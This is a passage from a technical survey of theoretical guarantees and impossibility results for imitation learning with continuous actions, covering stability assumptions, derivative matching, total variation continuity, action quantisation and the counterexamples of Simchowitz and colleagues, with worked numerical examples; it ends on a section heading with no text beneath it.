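The resulting regret bound is of order ε^α, where ε is the root mean squared error of the actions. In the system that multiplies distances by 1.15 per step, γ = 0.9 allows exponents up to about 0.75, so halving the bound requires reducing the error by a factor of about 2.5. At γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 decisions, the exponent falls to 0.07, and halving the bound requires reducing the error by a factor of 15,000. Maran and colleagues prove that the exponent can't be improved in general. Their guarantee covers every Lipschitz problem but is of little use for long episodes.

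Noise in the executed actions removes the exponent. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs both the expert's and the learner's actions, the bound depends on the average of Q over the noise, which is Lipschitz even where Q jumps. The factor L_Q becomes Q_max/σ, where Q_max is the largest absolute value of Q, and neither the environment nor the expert needs to be smooth. The factor is still large. With rewards of at most one point, γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a regret bound of one point requires an average action error of 0.00001. The learner is also compared with the noisy expert, whose return may be only slightly lower than without noise. Maran and colleagues added noise to nine trained controllers for a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker, and at least seven lost no significant return.

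### Learners whose errors die out

The Hölder argument lets differences grow until they fill the space. In many physical systems they shrink instead. A system with states x and actions a is *exponentially incrementally stable* with constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 if any two runs satisfy

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\,\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\,\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert .$$

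The first term is what remains of the initial difference, and the sum is what remains of the differences between the actions. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, two runs that start 10 centimetres apart and receive the same actions are at most about 3.5 centimetres apart after ten steps and 1.2 after twenty.

The definition has an open-loop and a closed-loop version. In the open-loop version, the a_k are the actions themselves, fixed without regard to the state. In the closed-loop version, a policy chooses the actions, and the a_k are disturbances added to them. A car on a straight road isn't stable in the open-loop sense. If its heading is off by 0.1 degrees and nobody corrects it, the car is half a metre off course after 300 metres and keeps drifting. With a competent driver, the car can be stable in the closed-loop sense.

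Simchowitz and colleagues prove that closed-loop stability of the *learner* prevents compounding error. Suppose each decision has a cost that changes by at most one unit per unit of change in state or action. If the learner's policy has Lipschitz constant L_π and its closed loop is stable with constants C and ρ, then

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{C\,(2+L_\pi)}{1-\rho}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat a_h-a^\star_h\rVert .$$

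The factor comes from changing one action by δ and letting the learner make all later decisions. The immediate cost changes by at most δ. The following states differ by at most Cδ, Cρδ, Cρ²δ and so on, which adds up to Cδ/(1 − ρ). The learner's later actions differ by at most L_π times as much. Together, these differences change the total cost by at most C(2 + L_π)δ/(1 − ρ). This is a Lipschitz bound on Q, and the result follows from the performance difference lemma.

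For C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L_π = 1, the factor is 30 for any horizon. If the learner's action is off by 0.0001 on average, its on-expert error over 1,000 decisions is 0.1 and its regret is at most 3. Over 10,000 decisions, the error is 1 and the regret is at most 30, so the average loss per decision doesn't increase.

This theorem requires only that the expert be deterministic. The harder condition concerns the stability of the learner's policy, and the recordings may not show whether the learner meets it, because stability depends on the dynamics of the system being controlled. Simchowitz and colleagues show that two stable systems can each have an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other.

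A pair of one-dimensional systems shows this. Let x be the signed distance from a target. In the first system the next state is 0.5x + a, and the expert chooses a = −x. In the second the next state is 0.5x − a, and the expert chooses a = x. Each system approaches the target without any control, and also under its own expert, which makes the next state −0.5x. If the first expert's rule controls the second system, the next state is 1.5x, so the distance grows more than 3,000-fold in twenty steps. A single recording would be enough to identify which of these two systems it came from. In two or more dimensions, recordings may not be enough to identify the system, and this leads to an exponential lower bound on execution error.

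### Restricting the learner to stable policies

If the dynamics are known, one can reject every candidate policy that fails to stabilise the system. In *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021) work out how many demonstrations imitation learning needs under this constraint, and how that number depends on the expert's stability.

Their measure of stability also covers systems that recover more slowly than exponentially. Take two runs from the same starting state, one of them with disturbances u_t, and let Δ_t be the distance between the runs. As long as all these quantities are below 1, the condition is

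$$\sum_{t}\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^{s}\;\le\;c\,\sum_{t}\lVert u_t\rVert$$

for some constant c and an exponent s ≥ 1. Exponentially stable systems have s = 1, so the total deviation is at most proportional to the total disturbance. A larger s means a weaker pull back to the undisturbed path when the deviation is small. For instance, Tu and colleagues describe a system whose restoring pull near the target is proportional to the distance raised to the power s. A constant disturbance of 0.0001 holds this system about 0.01 away from the target if s = 2, and about 0.1 away if s = 4.

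If the expert satisfies the condition and the learner is restricted to policies that satisfy it too, behaviour cloning needs on the order of

$$n\;\approx\;\frac{q\,H^{\,2s-2/s}}{\varepsilon^{2s}}$$

demonstrations, where q is now the number of parameters in the policy and ε is the total action error along the learner's own run. For s = 1 this is q/ε², with no dependence on the horizon. For s = 2 it is qH³/ε⁴. With H = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the number rises from 100 per parameter to ten billion. The required number grows more slowly than the horizon only if s is below about 1.28. The theorem also assumes that the expert belongs to the policy class.

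An expert's stability alone does not guarantee a small imitation error, as a linear example from Tu and colleagues shows. Without control, the first two coordinates of the state double at every step. The expert cancels both in a single step, so its closed loop is as stable as possible. Given n demonstrations, one episode in n starts displaced along the second coordinate on average, and the rest start displaced along the first. If n is large, there is at least an 18 per cent chance that all n demonstrations start along the first coordinate. A policy that corrects the first coordinate but leaves the second uncorrected then fits every demonstration perfectly. When an episode starts along the second coordinate, the displacement doubles at each step under this policy, so the expected total error over H decisions is at least 4(2^H − 1)/n. For 1,000 demonstrations and twenty decisions, this is about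 4,200.

The expert in this example is linear, deterministic, stabilising and in the policy class. A stability constraint on the learner would exclude the faulty policy, since a coordinate that doubles isn't stable.

Such a constraint is hard to impose on a neural network because it must hold throughout a region of states, not only at the recorded ones. Tu and colleagues approximated it with a penalty during training. On their adjustable system, with 250 demonstrations of 100 decisions each, the median distance between the learner's final state and the expert's rose from 0.34 at s = 2 to 2.07 at s = 6 for plain cloning, and from 0.15 to 1.90 with the penalty. The expert's stability therefore made more difference than the constraint did. In a test on a linear system, the constraint mattered only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce. Tu and colleagues left it out when they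 trained a simulated four-legged robot.

### Copying the expert's slopes

The faulty policy in the linear example agrees with the expert in every recorded state but reacts differently to a small sideways push. *TaSIL* (Taylor Series Imitation Learning; Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains the learner to match these reactions too. Its training loss compares the learner's and expert's actions along the expert's trajectories, as well as the derivatives of those actions with respect to the state, up to a chosen order. In the linear example, the first derivative at any one state contains the expert's whole rule, so a single demonstration would expose the fault.

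The stability assumption now concerns the expert only. Pfrommer and colleagues treat the learner's action in any state as the expert's action plus a disturbance, which is the difference between the two. The learner's run is then a disturbed run of the *expert's* closed loop. If that loop is incrementally stable, disturbances no larger than δ move the run by at most g(δ), for some gain function g. If the stability is exponential with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the effects of a repeated disturbance add up to at most g(δ) = 10δ.

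These disturbances occur in states the learner visits, which the recordings don't contain. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore consider a tube of radius ε around the expert's trajectory. Suppose the two policies differ by at most some δ everywhere in the tube, with g(δ) ≤ ε. As long as the learner has stayed in the tube, every disturbance so far has been at most δ, so the next state also lies in the tube. Since the learner starts on the expert's trajectory, it never leaves the tube, however long the episode.

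The remaining step is to ensure that the policies agree closely enough throughout the tube, using only evidence from its centre line. With g(δ) = 10δ and a radius of 0.05, they may differ by at most 0.005. If we know only that both policies have Lipschitz constant 1, their difference can increase by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 between the centre and the edge, which is twenty times the allowed difference. A narrower tube doesn't help, because this increase and the allowed difference both shrink in proportion to the radius.

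Smoothness solves this by limiting how far each policy can depart from its tangent. If both policies have second derivatives of at most 1, each departs by at most half the squared distance from the centre line. At a distance of 0.05, the two together therefore depart by at most 0.05² = 0.0025, which leaves another 0.0025 of the allowed difference for errors on the centre line. An action error of 0.001 and a slope error of 0.03 use this up, since the slope error contributes 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015. In a narrower tube the curvature term shrinks faster than the allowed difference, so a tube that works always exists.

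How many derivatives the learner must match depends on the gain function. Suppose g(δ) is proportional to δ^ν for small δ:

- If ν is greater than 1, matching actions is enough, and ordinary cloning has a guarantee.
- If ν is greater than 1/2, matching actions and slopes is enough.
- If ν is greater than 1/3, second derivatives are needed too, and so on.

The first case is rarer than it may appear. In most physical systems, a small change in the action changes the next state by a proportional amount, so ν can't exceed 1. The theorem for ordinary cloning therefore doesn't cover most robots and vehicles, even when the expert is perfectly smooth and exponentially stable.

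The number of demonstrations needed to keep the deviation to at most ε is of order ε^(−1/ν), divided by the accepted probability of failure. It is proportional to 1/ε for ν = 1 and to 1/ε² for ν = 1/2. This rate assumes that the policy class contains the expert. Pfrommer and colleagues tested the thresholds on a ten-dimensional system with an adjustable gain function. Learners that matched zero, one and two derivatives began to do markedly worse near ν = 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively, as predicted.

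They also cloned trained neural networks that control simulated walking bodies. Cloning with matched slopes nearly equalled or outperformed DAgger in every task, without corrections from the expert. These experts used ReLUs, a common type of unit whose output has kinks, so they didn't strictly meet the smoothness assumption. The method seems to work despite some violation of that assumption.

A greater obstacle is access to the expert's derivatives. A program can compute them if the expert is a neural network, or estimate them by querying the expert in slightly shifted states, and the theorem tolerates small errors in the estimates. A recording of a human driver contains neither the derivatives nor the answers to such queries. The exponential lower bounds do not apply to derivative matching, because they hold for learners that see only states and actions. *Distributionally Robust and Safe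 Imitation Learning* (2026) adds robustness and safety requirements to derivative matching, but still assumes that the expert's closed loop is locally stable.

### An obstacle passed on the left or on the right

All the stability conditions on the expert rule out a common behaviour, which is varying between equally good actions in the same situation. For example, when a robot approaches an obstacle head-on, the demonstrator may sometimes pass it on the left and sometimes on the right. *Imitating Complex Trajectories* (Block, Pfrommer and Simchowitz, 2023) uses this example to show why the theory needs different assumptions.

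No deterministic expert fits such data, because the same state occurs with two different actions. Suppose half of the demonstrations turn 10 degrees left and half turn 10 degrees right. The angle with the smallest mean squared error is zero, which leads straight into the obstacle. A deterministic expert could instead turn left from any position left of the centre and right from any other. But then the action jumps by 20 degrees at the centre line, so the expert isn't Lipschitz. The closed loop isn't incrementally stable either, because two runs that start a millimetre apart on different sides of the line end up on different sides of the obstacle.

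*Total variation continuity* allows for this behaviour. A policy π has this property if there is a function κ, small for small distances, such that for any two states x and x′

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(x),\pi(x')\big)\;\le\;\kappa\big(\lVert x-x'\rVert\big).$$

For example, if the probability of going left falls steadily from 1 to 0 over two metres of sideways position, a shift of two centimetres changes it by one percentage point. The angles must also vary at random, because total variation treats two slightly different fixed angles as entirely different. If a driver's average angle changes by one degree per ten centimetres, and the hand's unsteadiness has a standard deviation of half a degree, the total variation distance between the distributions of the angle at positions one centimetre apart is at most 0.1.

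This condition helps because two distributions at total variation distance 0.1 can be sampled jointly so that the draws are identical 90 per cent of the time. A learner slightly off the recorded path therefore usually takes exactly the action it would have taken on the path, including the choice of side. This restores the reasoning of the finite-action theorems, in which a learner that makes no departure loses nothing. Closeness in Wasserstein distance wouldn't be enough, because it only makes the two actions similar. Every deterministic Lipschitz policy has that property, including those whose errors grow exponentially.

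The theorem of Block and colleagues assumes that the learner is total variation continuous, which they ensure by adding noise to the states in training and again during execution. The expert needs neither this property nor stability. It may act at random, and its action distribution may jump from one state to the next. It may also have a memory, which matters because a person who has decided to go left sticks to that decision.

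Something else must then keep small errors from growing. Block and colleagues use simple feedback controllers, each of which pulls the system back towards one demonstration. The learner predicts short sequences of these controllers. An engineer can compute the controllers from a simulator with known, smooth dynamics. Many robot arms already have something similar, because the policy commands a target position and a built-in controller moves the arm there.

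The guarantee covers the distribution of states and actions at each moment separately. If half of the demonstrations are on the left at a given time, about half of the learner's runs are too. Without further assumptions, the learner may still combine early and late behaviour in ways that no demonstration does.

#### Why noise in the learner is not enough

Cao and Xie prove a related bound, assuming that the learner has total variation continuity with κ proportional to distance and that the system is exponentially stable along the expert's trajectories. The regret is at most of order H times the on-expert error. This bound is larger by a factor of H than the one for stable learners, but it doesn't require the learner to stabilise the system.

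Adding Gaussian noise to a Lipschitz learner is not enough to make it safe. With noise of standard deviation σ, κ has a slope of L_π/(2σ), so less noise makes κ steeper. If the expert is deterministic, the noise also adds an average action error of about 0.8σ at every decision. Multiplying the slope by this error gives about 0.4L_π for any σ, so the bound never becomes small. This agrees with the exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues, which apply to smooth learners with this kind of noise, among others. Total variation continuity is useful mainly when the expert is noisy too, because the learner's randomness then needn't count as error.

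### Actions rounded to a finite set

Many recent robot policies use the same network architecture as language models, which predicts one symbol at a time from a finite list. A *quantiser* therefore replaces each continuous action with one of finitely many representatives. The logarithmic loss works again, because the learner can assign positive probability to the representative of the expert's action. Quantising adds a rounding error ε_q at every decision, and more data does not remove it.

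Cao and Xie analyse how this error spreads. For a random expert, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q .$$

The first term is Foster and colleagues' rate for random experts. The second has two factors of H, for much the same reason as Ross and Bagnell's bound. Rounding moves the state by an amount proportional to ε_q, since the effects of earlier rounding fade. By total variation continuity, the probability that this shift changes the learner's choice is also proportional to ε_q at each of the H decisions. The proof allows for a loss of up to H points once a choice changes.

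With H = 100, log|Π| = 10 and 10,000 demonstrations, the first term is 3.2 points. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the quantiser has 256 equal bins, ε_q is about 0.004 and the second term is 39 points, ignoring constants. Reducing the second term to one point would take 10,000 bins. The bound is polynomial in the horizon, but with coarse bins, rounding adds more to it than the limited number of demonstrations does.

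The theorem divides its assumptions between expert, learner and environment in its own way:

| Theorem | Expert | Learner | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maran and colleagues, Lipschitz bound | Any | Lipschitz value function | – |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, upper bound | Deterministic | Lipschitz; stabilises the system | – |
| Tu and colleagues | Stabilises the system; in the policy class | Stabilises the system | Known dynamics |
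| Pfrommer and colleagues, slope matching | Stabilises the system; smooth; in the policy class | Smooth | Derivatives of the expert |
| Block and colleagues | May be random and have a memory | Total variation continuity | Controllers that stabilise each demonstration |
| Cao and Xie, random expert | After rounding, has total variation continuity and is in the policy class | Total variation continuity | Effects of action errors fade along the expert's trajectories |

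The stability in the last row is open-loop. It compares runs by the actions executed, so a demonstrator who goes left in one run and right in the next doesn't violate it. But errors must fade through the system's own dynamics, without the expert's corrections. A robot arm that tracks target positions may qualify. A car's sideways position doesn't, because errors in it don't fade without corrective steering.

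#### Equal bins and learned codes

A deterministic expert can't have total variation continuity unless its action stays constant over whole regions of states. Cao and Xie relax this condition for deterministic experts, requiring only that the expert's actions in two nearby states lie within a tolerance ε′ of each other, with a probability that approaches 1 as the states get closer.

Equal bins preserve this relaxed property. If the expert has Lipschitz constant L, its actions in two states at distance d differ by at most Ld. Rounding moves each action by at most ε_q, so the rounded actions differ by at most Ld + 2ε_q. For any tolerance ε′ above 2ε_q, this difference is within ε′ if d is at most (ε′ − 2ε_q)/L. The argument works because rounding moves every action by at most ε_q, including actions the expert never takes.

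With equal bins, the statistical term for a deterministic expert improves to H log|Π|/n. The term with H² disappears if the expert reacts weakly enough to the state. But if action errors of size δ can shift the state by 10δ, L must be below 0.1. The expert's action must then change by less than a tenth of the change in state, which would exclude most experts who actively correct their course.

A *learned* quantiser is a network trained to choose a small set of representative actions with a low average error on the expert's data. It can place them where the expert's actions are common, but nothing limits the error on rare actions. Suppose the expert steers between 3.0 and 3.1 degrees in one decision out of 10,000, and the quantiser represents these angles by 20 degrees. This adds only 0.0017 degrees to the average error. But the rounded policy may reach situations that call for those angles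 far more often than the expert does, because its other rounding errors shift the car.

Cao and Xie prove that the resulting loss can be severe by constructing a deterministic Lipschitz expert in an exponentially stable system and a learned quantiser whose average error is of order ε_q. Even with unlimited data, the rounded expert loses a fixed fraction of the H available points, however small ε_q is. If Gaussian noise disturbs the dynamics, the loss can still be of order H/|log ε_q|, which hardly shrinks as ε_q falls. A random expert with total variation continuity avoids the problem. Rounding cannot increase the total variation distance between two distributions, so the expert keeps this property under any quantiser, learned or not.

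For other experts, Cao and Xie propose that the learner also learn a model of how rounded actions change the state. The learner simulates a whole episode from the true starting state, then executes the simulated actions in the real system without reacting to the real state. The simulated states stay close to those in the recordings, so the policy does not need to be continuous. The rounding term falls from H²ε_q to Hε_q, or from 39 points to 0.4 in the example with 256 bins, and no learner can do better in general. This method requires a policy class that contains the rounded expert, a learned model that is accurate over the whole episode, and a system stable enough to run without feedback.

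## Impossibility theorems: when a smooth, stable expert is not enough

The guarantees for continuous actions all require something besides a well-behaved expert, such as a learner that stabilises the system or access to the expert's derivatives. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner can fail without such extra conditions, even when the expert is well-behaved. They construct problems in which the expert is deterministic, Lipschitz, smooth and exponentially stable, and the system is exponentially stable even without the expert, but ordinary learners' errors still grow exponentially with the horizon.

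### The main theorem

The theorem covers learners that return *simple* policies. A simple policy adds noise to a mean action that depends only on the current state. As a function of the state, the mean action has Lipschitz constant L and a second derivative of at most M, and the noise has the same distribution in every state. Examples include smooth deterministic networks and smooth networks with added Gaussian noise of fixed variance.

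Choose whole numbers s ≥ 2 and k ≥ 1, and let ε_n = n^(−s/k), where n is the number of demonstrations. There is then a family of problems, each consisting of a system and its expert, for which two things hold:

- Some learner that returns simple policies has an on-expert error of at most C₁ε_n on every problem in the family.
- For every learner that returns simple policies, the family contains a problem on which

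$$\text{execution error}\;\ge\;C_2\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

C₁ and C₂ depend only on s and k. If errors grow by 5 per cent per decision, an error of 0.000001 reaches 1 after 283 decisions. At that rate, lengthening the episode by 100 decisions multiplies the bound by about 131, until it reaches its ceiling of 1/(ML²). If ε_n is 1/√n, offsetting that increase takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

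The theorem concerns some families of stable systems, not all. Within such a family, every learner fails on at least one problem, but another learner may do well on that problem. In the published abstract, Simchowitz and colleagues write that "there exist stable dynamics" with this property, while the abstract of their earlier preprint is easier to misread as a claim about every stable system.

In a companion theorem for the same family, the expert's cost is exactly zero in every episode. The learner's cost still reaches the same order as the bound with a probability that doesn't shrink as n or H grows, so rare bad episodes don't explain the failure.

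A better training method doesn't help either, because the bound applies however the learner uses the demonstrations. It covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer a reward function from the demonstrations, and offline reinforcement learning, which trains on logged data with known rewards. The only condition is that the learner may not try anything out in the real system. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound holds even when the learner knows the cost function and the distribution of starting states, and the demonstrations run longer than H.

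### Two systems that need opposite corrections

For the one-dimensional systems 0.5x + a and 0.5x − a, each system's expert destabilises the other system, but a single demonstration is enough to tell the two systems apart. In two dimensions, all demonstrations can lie on a line along which two different systems behave identically.

Let the state be x = (x₁, x₂), and let the next state be Ax + a, where the matrix A describes how the system moves by itself and a is the action. The expert chooses a = Kx. The construction has an adjustable parameter μ, and for μ = 0.2 the two systems and their experts are

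$$A_{\text{drift}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.3\\-0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad K_{\text{drift}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1.2&-0.3\\0.3&0\end{pmatrix},$$

$$A_{\text{flip}}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.95&0.3\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad K_{\text{flip}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&-0.3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both systems are stable without any control. A linear system is exponentially stable if all its eigenvalues (its long-run growth factors) are below 1 in absolute value. The drifting system has the eigenvalue 0.9 twice. If it starts at (1, 0), x₁ rises to about 1.6 in the first six or seven steps and then decays toward zero. The flipping system has eigenvalues −0.95 and 0.6, so x₁ changes sign at every step while it slowly shrinks.

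Each system is also stable with its own expert. The matrix A + K is the same in both cases. It sets x₁ to zero in one step and multiplies x₂ by 0.6.

If each expert controls the other's system, both systems become unstable. The drifting expert subtracts 1.2x₁ because the drifting system would otherwise take x₁ to 1.2x₁. The flipping system takes x₁ to −0.95x₁ without any correction, so subtracting 1.2x₁ gives −2.15x₁. The flipping expert in the drifting system multiplies x₁ by 2.15 at each step. In both cases, a displacement grows more than 2,000-fold in ten steps.

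Suppose every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, for example at (0, 1). Both experts choose the action (−0.3, 0), and both systems move to (0, 0.6). The next action is (−0.18, 0), the next state is (0, 0.36), and so on. The two systems produce identical demonstrations, no matter how many are recorded or how long they last.

A linear learner that matches these recordings must respond to x₂ exactly as the experts do, but the recordings don't constrain its response to x₁. Let r be the coefficient of x₁ in the first component of the learner's action. At each step, the drifting system multiplies x₁ by 1.2 + r and the flipping system multiplies it by r − 0.95.

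| Response r | Factor in the drifting system | Factor in the flipping system |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (the drifting expert's) | 0 | −2.15 |
| −0.125 (the best compromise) | 1.075 | −1.075 |
| 0.95 (the flipping expert's) | 2.15 | 0 |

The drifting system is stable only for r between −2.2 and −0.2, and the flipping system only for r between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice of r makes at least one system unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the worse factor is always at least 1 + μ/4, which is 1.05 here and makes an error grow about 131-fold in 100 steps. The best r in this example gives a factor of 1.075, which makes the error grow almost 1,400-fold in the same number of steps.

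A learner that does nothing would keep both systems stable, but its action error would be 0.3 per unit of x₂ in states the expert visits all the time. The instability therefore comes from imitation. Many policies stabilise both systems, but no linear policy does so while agreeing with the experts on the recorded line.

### Where the first small error comes from

These two systems alone don't prove the theorem, because a learner can copy a linear expert exactly after a few demonstrations and then never leaves the line x₁ = 0. The construction must therefore include something that pushes the learner off the line, while no demonstration shows what an expert does there.

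Simchowitz and colleagues do this by attaching a regression problem, the task of estimating an unknown function from examples. They add k coordinates to the state and start half of the episodes in a separate region, three units from the origin. In those episodes, the added coordinates initially contain a random input z, and the expert's first action pushes along x₁ by an amount proportional to g(z), where g is an unknown smooth function. The system subtracts the same amount, so the expert lands at the origin and stays there, and the rest of the recording contains only zeros.

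The learner has to estimate g from these examples. They contain no noise, so the learner could recover a linear g exactly, and the construction therefore needs a nonlinear one. For suitable classes of nonlinear functions, the best possible error is of order n^(−s/k). In the standard case, k is the number of input variables and s is the number of bounded derivatives. Any error in the estimate of g puts the learner slightly off the origin, in the direction of x₁.

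The other half of the episodes start close to the origin with x₁ = 0. They show the learner how the expert responds in every direction except x₁. Smooth transition functions join the two regions, and the nonlinear terms are small enough that the whole system stays stable.

Suppose the learner's estimate places it at x₁ = 0.001. With the best compromise, this error exceeds 1 after 96 more steps. Testing the learner on held-out demonstrations would not reveal this growth, because the measured error would be about 0.001 at the first decision and zero at every later one.

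The linear argument also applies when the learner's policy is nonlinear but smooth, because such a policy stays close to its tangent near the origin. It holds until the error is large enough for the curvature to matter. The learner can also avoid the instability by responding differently from the experts near the origin, for example by doing nothing. Its error is then at least of order 1/(ML²), which is why the bound is capped at that order.

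Noise with the same distribution in every state doesn't help the learner. The construction includes another unknown sign, which slightly changes where a wrong first action leads. If two runs differ only in this sign and receive the same noise, the noise cancels in the difference between them. In one of the two systems this difference grows exponentially, so at least one of the runs must end up far from the origin.

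### The role of unknown dynamics

The argument fails if the learner knows the system. A learner that knows it is in the drifting system can choose r = −1.2, or any other value in the stable range. More generally, a learner that knows its system can apply the stability constraint of Tu and colleagues, which may require a lot of computation but prevents exponential error growth.

The recordings contain information about the dynamics only along the expert's path, where they show which state follows each action.

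Knowing one safe policy doesn't tell the learner how to imitate the expert without causing a disaster. This is true even if the learner knows that doing nothing stabilises every system in this family.

### Policies that escape

The proof requires a policy that is smooth, depends only on the current state and has the same kind of noise everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a policy lacking any one of these properties can defeat the construction. Their ideas are easiest to follow with the two expert responses, r = −1.2 and r = 0.95.

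A policy that depends on time can alternate between the two responses. If the first is right, x₁ drops to zero immediately; otherwise, it grows by a factor of 2.15 and drops to zero at the next step. A policy with memory can do better because it uses the last two states to determine how the system moved and chooses the response that fits. The construction also fails against a policy that commits to three actions at a time, a form of action chunking.

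A deterministic policy without memory can use the size of x₁, instead of a clock, to decide when to switch responses. It divides the possible sizes into bands, each reaching from some value to 4.62 times that value, and uses the two responses in alternate bands. If the response in the current band is wrong, x₁ grows into the next band within two steps, and the other response then removes it. x₁ grows at most 4.62-fold in total. However, the bands get narrower towards zero and the response changes abruptly at each boundary, so the policy has no finite M.

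The third option is to toss a coin at every step. Half the time the learner picks the right response, and x₁ is zero from then on. Otherwise x₁ grows by a factor of 2.15. If x₁ starts at one millionth, it takes about 18 wrong choices in a row to bring it close to 1, which has a probability of one in 262,144. If the cost can't exceed 1, the expected cost of the displacement at any step is at most about 3.7 millionths. The action is more random the further x₁ is from zero, so this policy isn't simple, although its mean is linear.

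All of these except the policy with a memory need to know the two candidate responses in advance, and a learner that has only recordings doesn't know them. The examples show that the theorem needs its restriction to simple policies, but not that a more flexible network would discover a suitable strategy during training. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary.

### Policies whose randomness depends on the state

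Another theorem covers learners like the one that tosses a coin. The mean action must still be Lipschitz and smooth, but the noise may vary with the state. Roughly, the noise must be at least α standard deviations from its mean with probability at least p in every direction, which rules out noise that consists only of rare, enormous deviations. The theorem allows Gaussian noise whose size depends on the state and random choices between a few smooth policies.

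For the same family of problems and a sufficiently large n, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that

$$\text{root mean square cost}\;\ge\;C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\;\varepsilon_n^{\,1-\beta}\right\},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{C'\left(1+\log\frac{1}{\alpha p}\right)}.$$

The error again grows exponentially, but only up to ε_n^(1−β). This ceiling falls as the number of demonstrations increases, though more slowly than ε_n.

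The proved gap is very small. The proof takes C′ to be at least 100, so β is at most 0.01. For an ε_n of one in a million, the ceiling is then at most 1.15 times ε_n, ignoring the constant C. The theorem therefore shows that these learners improve more slowly on execution than on the expert's states, but not that the loss matters in practice.

Using the root mean square also matters, because it gives rare large errors more weight. The coin-tossing policy's average error is at most 3.7 in a million, but its root mean square error reaches about 0.0019. Simchowitz and colleagues suspect that a sharper analysis would give the same bound for the average. The coin-tossing policy shows that the exponential growth in this construction must stop at a ceiling of this kind.

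### Systems that are unstable without the expert

All the escapes above rely on the fact that the learner has few possibilities to hedge between. If the system may be unstable without control, there is a family of problems in which no hedge works. Here Simchowitz and colleagues place no restriction on the learner at all. Its policy may be random, abrupt and dependent on the whole history. For every such learner, some problem in the family has

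$$\text{execution error}\;\ge\;C_2\,\min\{2^{H}\varepsilon_n,\,1\},$$

although the on-expert error can again be of order ε_n. An error of one in a million now needs only 20 decisions to reach 1. The experts are still smooth and deterministic, and they are as stabilising as possible, since they remove every disturbance in a single step.

In this construction, the system stretches any displacement by a fixed factor at each step and rotates it in an unknown direction. The expert knows the rotation and pushes exactly the opposite way, but the learner must choose its push without knowing the direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any push chosen in advance. With 50 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.14, so even a push of the ideal length shortens the displacement by only about 1 per cent.

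Remembering earlier steps doesn't help the learner, because each step has a new rotation. The construction changes the rotation without a clock by sending the state through a series of separate small regions, each with its own rotation. After its first action, the expert passes exactly through the centre of each region, where there is no displacement to correct, so the demonstrations contain no information about the rotations.

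The theorem requires H to be at most ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state coordinates. An episode of 100 decisions needs at least 43 coordinates, and one of 1,000 decisions needs at least 61. For a seven-joint robot arm described by 14 positions and velocities, the theorem covers episodes of at most two decisions. Simchowitz and colleagues think some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. In one dimension there are only two directions, so a coin toss picks the right one half the time.

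### Are the examples contrived?

Simchowitz and colleagues argue that the two stable systems meet every usual criterion for an easy problem, so they shouldn't be dismissed as artificial. Disturbances die out exponentially whether or not the expert is acting, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. A single action of moderate size can move the system from any state to any other. The supervised learning problem is also tractable, and more complex policies wouldn't reduce the on-expert error. A particular learner's value function may still fail to be Lipschitz, but they caution against calling a problem "unrealistically pathological" for that reason.

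This reply shows that no general guarantee can be proved from the expert's smoothness and stability alone, because one counterexample is enough to rule it out, however artificial. The counterexample is weaker evidence of how often such failures occur in practice, and it has some features that a real machine may lack.

One of them is the flipping. Sampling a physical process that follows a linear differential equation at regular intervals always gives a matrix with a positive determinant. The determinant of A_flip is −0.57, so the system could come from a digital controller that overcorrects, but not from sampling such a process alone. A different two-dimensional pair of the same form can have positive determinants, but then one of its systems must oscillate so fast that there are fewer than four decisions per cycle. An engineer would probably notice oscillation that fast, and even a crude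 model of the machine would be enough to tell which of the two systems it was.

The unstable construction is more realistic in one respect, since many machines need constant correction. But their instability need not take a new and unpredictable direction at every step, as it does in the construction. Whether a given task is stable without feedback has to be tested. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a test that disturbs one action, replays the remaining actions unchanged and measures how quickly the effect grows or fades.

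The assumption most easily broken in both constructions is that the demonstrations are perfect. In the two-dimensional example, a single noiseless recording that started slightly off the line x₁ = 0 would show how the expert responds to x₁ and identify the system. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth if a smooth, stabilising expert's data are sufficiently spread out. A human operator whose hand wanders a little may therefore be a safer teacher than a program that follows the same path exactly every time, provided the recordings also show how the operator corrects these deviations.

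## Theorems that replace an assumption about the expert by a change in data or execution

The counterexamples of Simchowitz and colleagues work because the demonstrations never show how the expert would respond to certain displacements, so the learner has to guess. A guarantee becomes possible again if the data contain such displacements, or if the learner executes its actions in a way that makes a wrong guess harmless.

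### Expert data that spread in every direction

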